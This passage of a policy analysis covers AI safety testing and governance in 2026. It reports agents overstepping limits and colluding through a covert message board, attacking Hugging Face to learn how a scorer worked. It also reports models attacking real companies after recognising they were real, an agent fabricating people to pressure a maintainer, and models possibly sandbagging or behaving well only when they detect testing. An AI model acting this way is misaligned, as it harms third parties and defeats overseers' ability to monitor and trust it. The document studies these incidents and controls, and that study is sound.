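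AISI considered this the main limitation of its report on GPT-6 Astra. If Astra attacked because it had guessed that the software projects were fake, the 29.2% overstates how often it would attack real ones. If it held back in some runs because it suspected it was being watched, the figure is too low. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. This is a cautious conclusion, given that agents from two developers had attacked real organisations earlier that year.

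Removing the clues is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that such clues can remain for a model to find, but it was about what an agent could discover, so it does not show how often a model would look for them during an ordinary test.

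Good behaviour is the hardest result to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that such a model would misbehave in every test it failed to recognise but behave well in the rest. If it recognised nine tests in ten, one clean test would reduce the 10% only to about 9%. If it recognised one in ten, a clean test would reduce the 10% to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is why testers put so much effort into making tests realistic. Repeating an unrealistic test helps little, because a model that recognises a simulated company once will probably recognise it in the next hundred runs as well.

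Tests of ability suffer less from this. A model cannot fake the skill to complete a 32-step attack, whatever it believes about the network. But it could hide that skill, which would undermine an argument that it is safe because it can't carry out the attack. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting such sandbagging. Access to the chain of thought helps, but the research on cheating suggests that testers should not rely on it, since models often took forbidden shortcuts without first mentioning them.

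More realistic tests can be riskier. A simulation connected to the real internet would contain fewer clues that it is a test, but during AISI's 122-run comparison of two ranges, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. A developer can reduce such clues more safely by replaying its employees' past work, and OpenAI's use of internal Codex tasks may be an example. Outsiders would need the developer to share that material.

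### The version tested and the version released

Because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, testers with early access may be examining something that no customer will ever use.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of how results for one version of a model can understate what a later version can do. Epoch distinguishes an early version from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April. AISI's first published results, in which the model completed 3 of 10 runs, came from an earlier version, and its May results came from the stronger one. For about a month, the published results therefore understated the capabilities of the model those partners already had. Epoch thinks some of the people who found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were looking at scores for the early version. AISI concluded that its estimates can change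 as much with a later version of the same model as with a new release.

OpenAI made the opposite point about Zero Energy, replying that AISI had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released version had stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair reason to doubt that every ChatGPT customer can now break into a hardened network. It does not affect AISI's finding about the model's underlying ability, which would matter if somebody stole the model or got past its safeguards.

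Testers need the model without safeguards to measure its ability, and the finished product to judge the safeguards. For the work on biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave AISI several versions, including helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. It also switched off particular protections so that AISI could examine others separately. Finally, it let AISI test the complete product, which revealed configuration faults that tests of the model alone would probably have missed.

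AISI's generous access makes it harder to infer everyday risk from its results. AISI could see how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI did not ban AISI's accounts for suspicious activity, as it might have banned a criminal's. Some of the weaknesses AISI found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover. The number of successful attacks is therefore more useful for deciding what OpenAI should fix than for estimating how exposed the public was.

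Fixing a model creates another untested version. If Alder, the invented model that could attack water pumps, were retrained, testers could repeat their automated tests within days because the tests would already exist. But those tests would show only whether the known weakness was gone, and retraining can introduce a new one, so testers would also have to run new attacks. OpenAI says it does both for GPT-6 Astra, checking it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and running new automated attacks.

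## What happens outside the testing window

Even a faultless pre-release test shows only what a model was like in the last few weeks before launch. By then the developer has trained the model for months, run its own experiments on it and perhaps let staff use it. After launch, the developer updates the model and connects it to new tools. If it publishes the weights, other people can alter the model too. Some models never leave the company, so they have no testing window. One such model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

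### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own exercise. To see the most the models could do, it reduced their training to refuse and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. It intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another.

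The first warning signs had come two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using this improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
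| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the software store, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store and restarts its hacking tests; agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
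| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board up to 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

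No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Most of them were stuck on exercises that appeared to be impossible. The benchmark had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

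Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders reached a limited set of its internal datasets and several of its credentials, but that it found no sign of tampering with its public models. Its staff detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's tests ran until 19 July, and in their last week agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

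The outside investigation was narrow. The three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's explanation for why it failed to act on several warnings, the failure that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with. OpenAI says the people who led the response in early July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

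No pre-release window applied to any of this activity. The main model was a research prototype "never intended for public release", OpenAI (2026) said a week after disclosing its part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, on Greenblatt's figures. OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to the US government and launched it widely on 9 July, while the hacking tests were running. Officials who had examined GPT-5.6 had no reason to look at the prototype, which OpenAI did not plan to sell. Introducing the 30-day framework earlier would have made no difference, because the prototype had no planned release date to set the start of the 30 days.

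### When the test itself does harm

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations in total. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including at least one of the six.

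Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left them online, so they did not have to escape to reach real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after its reasoning identified the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model also broke into a real company, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was not part of the exercise.

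Anthropic sees these incidents mainly as operational failures. That is a fair description of the internet connection, but less so of the behavior of Opus 4.7, which had evidence that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic hopes newer models will behave better, though it concedes that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The UK's AISI also had an incident, during its July comparison of two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

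AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for older models and did not reconsider soon enough. The actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. As at OpenAI, some agents had been working on exercises that looked unsolvable, in this case because AISI had set up the instructions wrongly. Others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

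AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. This will make the tests somewhat less realistic and their results somewhat less useful. The incidents also complicate the case for more testing, whether voluntary or compulsory. Each additional tester given a model with its safeguards off creates another place from which the model could do damage, so a law requiring developers to hand over such models would also need to set security standards for testers.

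### Models at work inside the company

The same problem arises with internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it. Staff may use a new model to write code, run experiments or train its successor. The model may have access to company systems that no customer would get, and fewer safeguards than the product on sale.

Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier examples, had started using it to work on the company's software in December 2026. Alder would have been in use for about three months before the government's testing window opened on 1 March. If it had weakened a security check in January, the testers in March might have measured its hacking ability accurately without learning about the weakened check.

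OpenAI says that before the attack it monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that went wrong. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so it may do less well on one that looks different.

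OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the rule also covers any other use with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and can relax them.

Outsiders can examine this stage only with the developer's consent, whether they are government testers, embedded evaluators or auditors under the White House Accord.

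A law could require a test before any internal use, but testing a model requires running it, which can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of how dangerous they were. For new models, secure test environments and monitoring from the first training run would probably prevent more harm than an earlier testing deadline.

### The argument over open-weight models

The US framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, although their release is the hardest to undo. In June, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have disabled the copies people had downloaded, and anyone with a copy could have trained away the model's refusals.

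The administration has not published its reasons, so any account of them is partly guesswork. The most likely reason is that Cairncross wants to spread American open models abroad, and developers might see even a voluntary review as a first step towards restrictions. Officials may also think the matter is less urgent because open models trail the best closed ones. A rule against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded would be almost impossible to enforce, which may be why the framework, as Axios describes it, explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

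Open models also help defenders, as the July attack showed. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in-house. The model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

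Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in making this point, but it added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Another remedy is to give defenders fuller access to closed models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that does this for vetted defenders. A company that joins such a programme before an attack has less need for an open model, though it still has to send its evidence to somebody else's servers.

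The objection to the exclusion is that testing a model before release is most useful when nobody can reverse the release. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities seen in July. If the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured held for GPT-5.6 Sol, a similarly capable open model would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. Attackers could download it on the same day as everyone else, so defenders would have no head start unless the developer arranged one.

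The probable reasons for the exclusion justify leaving open models alone after release, but are much weaker reasons not to test them beforehand. A voluntary test would not stop the developer from publishing the weights, and it might give hospitals and software companies a few weeks to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. An American developer can still offer an open model to the Commerce Department's centre, but the framework reportedly does not encourage this. Chinese developers would presumably avoid either arrangement, so testers would have to examine their models after release.

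### Changes after the launch

A closed model can change a great deal after launch without anyone retraining it. The developer may let it browse the web, remember past conversations or control other programs. Suppose Alder, which launched on 12 May, could read customers' email and pay their invoices by July. The tests in March would have shown whether it could attack a water pump, but not whether a stranger's email could trick it into sending money.

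OpenAI's figures suggest that a model's setup greatly affects its behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its products are safer than its experiments, and it probably is. But it also means that a good result for ChatGPT is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a customer's own software, with different instructions.

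AISI Japan, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that a model's behaviour takes shape through contact with real users, data and tools, so nobody can fully determine it before deployment. Methods for monitoring models in use are still immature. In a March report on such monitoring, NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking.

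The US executive order does not provide for retesting a model when the developer changes it. The Commerce Department's centre and AISI can both retest models, but neither has the staff to keep up with every update.

### Who has to report an incident

Testers cannot watch everything, so governments need to hear quickly when something goes wrong. The White House presented its framework to companies about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The final version contained no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release, according to people who spoke to Axios for *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and existing state laws would not have covered the Hugging Face case. The EU, however, requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents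 to regulators. A White House official said only that work with the industry to implement the framework was continuing.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach, and to preserve evidence after an incident.

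Two of the practices are directly relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. The first is that developers should resume work only after checking that their new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July without understanding the message board, and agents were back on the internet the same day. The agencies also invite developers to report incidents and near-misses to the Commerce Department's centre and the NSA. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May would almost certainly have qualified, and reporting it then would have alerted the government about six weeks before the attack.

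Anthropic's cases fit the definition less clearly. It had told its models to break into a target and had set no limits on where they could look, so it is debatable whether the attacks were "uninstructed". But the definition also covers implicit rules, and a simulated exercise surely has an implicit rule against breaking into real companies.

The practices have no legal force, but a law firm's article in the National Law Review predicts that they will become a yardstick in contracts, insurance and lawsuits. A company that had ignored all ten would have to explain why in court after an incident, but only if the incident became known.

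METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner. The October practices only recommend outside investigation, so the developer decides whether to allow one and how far it can go.

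Britain is closer to a legal duty to report AI incidents. In his October speech Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near-misses. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. On 24 November the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

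Some members of the Lords wanted to go further. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lionel Tarassenko cited the July attack when he proposed amendments to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government opposed the single regulator. It also rejected the emergency "kill switch", arguing that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026), an objection that does not apply to a duty to report.

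The effect of the reporting duty will depend on who has to report. Lord Birt complained that the bill covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. If only the operators of such services had to report, the government would miss attacks that the victims had not noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed theirs. A duty on developers would cover such attacks, but most developers are American and run their tests outside the UK. Neal Swaelens, the head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they worked. He pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to come to light.

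## Who checks the testers when results and rules are secret

Outsiders cannot judge any mistakes in reviews under the US 30-day framework, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and the White House has published neither the framework nor the results of any review. Developers, hospitals and most members of Congress have to trust that officials chose sensible tests, ran them competently and treated companies alike. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts of tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026, so outsiders can judge their mistakes.

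### How the White House withheld the framework

Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark and, with it, the threshold for a covered model. It does not classify the framework, which tells developers how to take part, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that policymakers had expected to see the details. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the order does not require the framework to be published either.

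OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that they asked the government not to interfere with developers' A/B tests during development, and that the White House agreed. (An A/B test compares how two versions of a product perform.) The request seems reasonable, but three large companies helped shape rules that many of their competitors cannot read.

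On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, but that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials presented the text to companies at the White House but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely largely on memory, Axios reported. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean".

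Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling". Forlini quotes him objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. People who disagree about regulation made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies had read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome rules, saw a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape in private. Nolan (2026) reports both reactions in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

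A more practical problem for smaller developers is finding out how the framework applies to them. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it, although Forlini reports that various smaller companies attended that day's meeting. Companies working on open-weight models, which the framework reportedly leaves out, did not know whether they could submit them anyway. Some expect to benefit from fewer obligations, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even though the framework gives no such approval.

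Even the meaning of basic terms is uncertain. Nolan took the reported limit on "employees" using a model during its review to mean the developer's own staff, not the government's. If so, a company that used a new model to write its software might have to stop for up to 30 days, which would be a major disruption but also a real safeguard. Anyone with access to the text could probably check whose employees it means.

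### What a lawsuit has brought out

The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported, and has since refused a formal request for it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

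The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director said that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release. An accompanying index describes the records, and the fullest account of that index is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny.

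| Records withheld | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information; privilege for official deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

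Even this bare list shows that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The 28 messages over 12 weeks also indicate that the early-release stage was in use over the summer, but not how many models or developers were involved.

The national security claim relies on an exemption for classified information, but in August the official had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the remark may have been careless. The claim of privilege looks weaker for a finished policy than for a draft. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that the cyber director's office and the other agencies involved do not have executive privilege, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

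The government may still win, because it needs only one valid exemption for each passage and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. But a judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of anything the exemptions don't cover. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A public set of hacking tasks would show criminals which skills the NSA considers most dangerous and give them a ready-made way to compare models. Developers could also train on the tasks, deliberately or because copies had spread across the web, and a high score might reflect memory more than skill. A company that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could train its model to fail the tasks or, if the NSA published the threshold, aim to score just below it.

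Confidentiality also encourages developers to share information. The law firm Jenner & Block, in its commentary *New AI Executive Order*, considers the order's protections critical for developers who worry that information about their models will spread, for example through public records requests. When OpenAI gave the British and American institutes details of its safeguards and their known weaknesses, it presumably expected that those details would not reach competitors or attackers.

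Congress can still oversee testing that is kept secret from the public, because its intelligence committees can question the NSA in private. But on 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, who sits on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the administration to ask what its policy was, including who decides that a model is a security risk, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The framework could also be divided into an unclassified document and a classified annex.

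Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a similar distinction. He accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

| Information | Harm from publishing it | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Attackers could study them and developers could train on them | Strong |
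| Threshold for a covered model | Developers could aim just below it | Fairly strong |
| Flaws that testers found | Attackers could exploit them | Strong until the developer has fixed them |
| Names of trusted partners | Rivals would learn who a developer's customers are, and thieves where to look for access | Moderate |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Applicants might tailor their claims to fit | Weak |
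| Procedure, including who reviews a model and how to appeal | Little | Weak |
| Number of models reviewed | A very recent figure might give away a coming launch | Weak for an annual total |

An annual total for the framework would be a modest step, since the Commerce Department gave a running total for its own centre in May. It would show whether developers were using the framework, and Congress could tell from a sharp fall that they had stopped.

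The Daily Signal also mentions a defence that the framework is still evolving, and reports that officials were considering extending it to open models. If the framework is still changing, the government could publish a dated version and replace it later, as NIST does with draft standards. A company planning a launch needs the current rules even if they may change.

Keeping the procedure secret also has commercial costs. Campus Technology points out that a business could be told a model had been through government testing without knowing which tests officials ran, what counted as passing or how the model compared with others. The five senators, responding to the June export controls, feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. Those controls had little to do with the framework, but foreign customers may not care which legal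 power the government used. In September civil society groups argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that more public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China.

### An outside check on the NSA

Even if the benchmark has to stay secret, someone with a security clearance could check it. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists is based on this idea. She objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors.

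Such errors are easy to make. AISI disclosed that its hardest cyber range had a faulty router setting, so readers could take the fault into account. A similar fault in the NSA's benchmark might lead the agency to label a fairly weak model as covered or, if the fault made the tasks impossible, to miss a dangerous one. Developers would have little chance of noticing, since they may never see their results.

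Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres are run by contractors but depend on federal support. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked on AI and cyber security. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before officials decide whether to authorise it.

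Their contracts should keep these centres independent of developers, but they are less clearly independent of the government. Each must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). Liu sees the centres' existing ties to the agencies building the benchmark as an advantage, which they are for technical work. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that relied on the department for funding might hesitate to call the NSA's threshold badly designed. It would help if the centre also sent its findings to the intelligence committees.

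Liu concedes that an outside assessor would add time and cost, but the delay depends on what the centres assess. A centre that needed a week with every model would use almost a quarter of a full 30-day window. If it examined the benchmark between launches and reviewed a sample of past decisions, it could find most systematic mistakes without delaying any model. The centre would then catch an error about a particular model too late, but the label creates no legal duty, so the harm would usually be limited.

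Another Federation of American Scientists paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, proposes a new centre at the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop ways of measuring AI models and could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office. Being outside the Defense Department, it would be better placed to criticise the NSA, but the government would first have to create it, whereas Liu's candidates already exist.

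### Who qualifies for early access

Liu wants NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA before publishing its function-based criteria for trusted partners. A water company might qualify if it served more than a set number of people, had engineers who could install patches quickly, and could keep a powerful hacking tool away from unauthorised staff. A company that fell short would know what to improve, and one that met every condition but was still refused would have grounds to complain.

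It is not yet clear whether such a company could apply. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said it withheld the 28 messages because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. If developers' customers make up most of the pool, a large bank that already buys from OpenAI or Anthropic has a good chance of early access, while a rural hospital with no such contract may never be considered, even though rural hospitals are among the operators the order is meant to help.

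The customer lists are a fair reason to withhold names, but not to withhold criteria. The index does not show whether written criteria exist, because Protect Democracy asked for documents that identified the partners.

Published criteria would also protect officials from suspicion. Without them, an official who chose every partner on merit could not easily prove it. Protect Democracy says the executive branch is choosing which customers get a technology of great economic value, and that this administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another. Protect Democracy is the plaintiff and has reason to put the case strongly. Its claim that the process has no legal authority "of any kind" seems overstated for a scheme that developers can decline.

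### What each government publishes

AISI publishes much more than the American testers. It has released detailed results for named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, along with the number of runs and the weaknesses of its tests. It also reported an incident of its own in July. Outsiders can therefore check one source against another. For example, AISI's ranking of two OpenAI models contradicted OpenAI's ranking.

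The US Commerce Department's centre used to publish reports on the models it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. It has since stopped, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

*White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the anonymous tracker The Standing, attributes the halt to a June instruction from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, pending the new framework. This explanation is unconfirmed. The timing fits, but the tracker also credits the centre with publishing more than 40 evaluations, while the Commerce Department had claimed only that the centre had completed that many.

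The same Associated Press story contrasts this with car safety, where the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Publishing AI test results can be riskier than publishing crash-test scores, because a precise account of how a model broke into a network might help an attacker. AISI's reports suggest that testers can publish success rates, costs and limitations without giving away the method.

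Publishing an outline of the methods would also let outsiders judge whether the tests suit AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the NSA's benchmark has this weakness.

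Neither government routinely discloses which models it has asked for and not received, how long it had access to each model it tested, or what the developer did about each finding. The British government refuses to give a running commentary on testing, so AISI's reports cover only some of its results, and readers cannot tell how the unpublished ones compare. After each model's launch, a short notice giving the dates of access, the risks tested and whether the safeguards were on would fill much of this gap without revealing any test tasks.

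### Whether the agencies have enough people

When testing is secret, the testers' skill matters more, because nobody outside can correct their mistakes. The Commerce Department's centre has a budget of $10 million. If each specialist cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, a plausible but invented figure, the whole budget would cover 40 people, well under half of AISI's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing.

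The centre also lacks a permanent director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director in July, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October, CNA relayed news of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The move could take some of a small organisation's most experienced people away from day-to-day testing.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" while officials also encourage the largest companies to hire outside evaluators or set up their own. More money alone would not make that mission clearer. Private auditors could study a company's controls while the government tests for dangers that require secret knowledge to assess, but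 the administration has not published a plan for dividing the work.

In June the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately.

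CISA, through which Homeland Security helps lead the 30-day framework, is much larger but has been shrinking. By June the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration's approach. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump took office, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. These losses also affect the work that follows testing. If reviewers find that a model can break into the software that runs water pumps, someone has to reach thousands of utilities and help them install a patch, which is the kind of work CISA does.

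Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The civilian agencies would need rebuilding before they could take the lead. Their weakness also matters under the present order, which requires the NSA director to consult the head of CISA before deciding that a model is covered. CISA can catch a mistake only if it still has specialists who know enough to challenge the NSA's reasoning.

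## What compulsory testing looks like elsewhere and in draft laws

Among the main laws on advanced AI, only China's requires a company to satisfy officials before it releases a model to the public. The European Union requires developers to test their strongest models and lets regulators examine them, but developers can release a model without waiting for a regulator's decision. American state laws require documents and, in Illinois, audits. The table compares the laws by who must act, before what event, who does the testing, what authorities can do about a bad result and what the penalty is for a breach.

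| Law | Who must act, and when | Who tests | State's powers after a bad result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of models with "systemic risk", before launch and afterwards | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | Demand safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
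| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers; California requires a report by each launch, Illinois a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer; in Illinois an auditor also checks the company | No approval or refusal of a launch | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers of services that can sway public opinion, before public launch | The provider, with checks by the internet regulator | Withhold registration, order changes or suspend the service | Fines under other laws; suspension |

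### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

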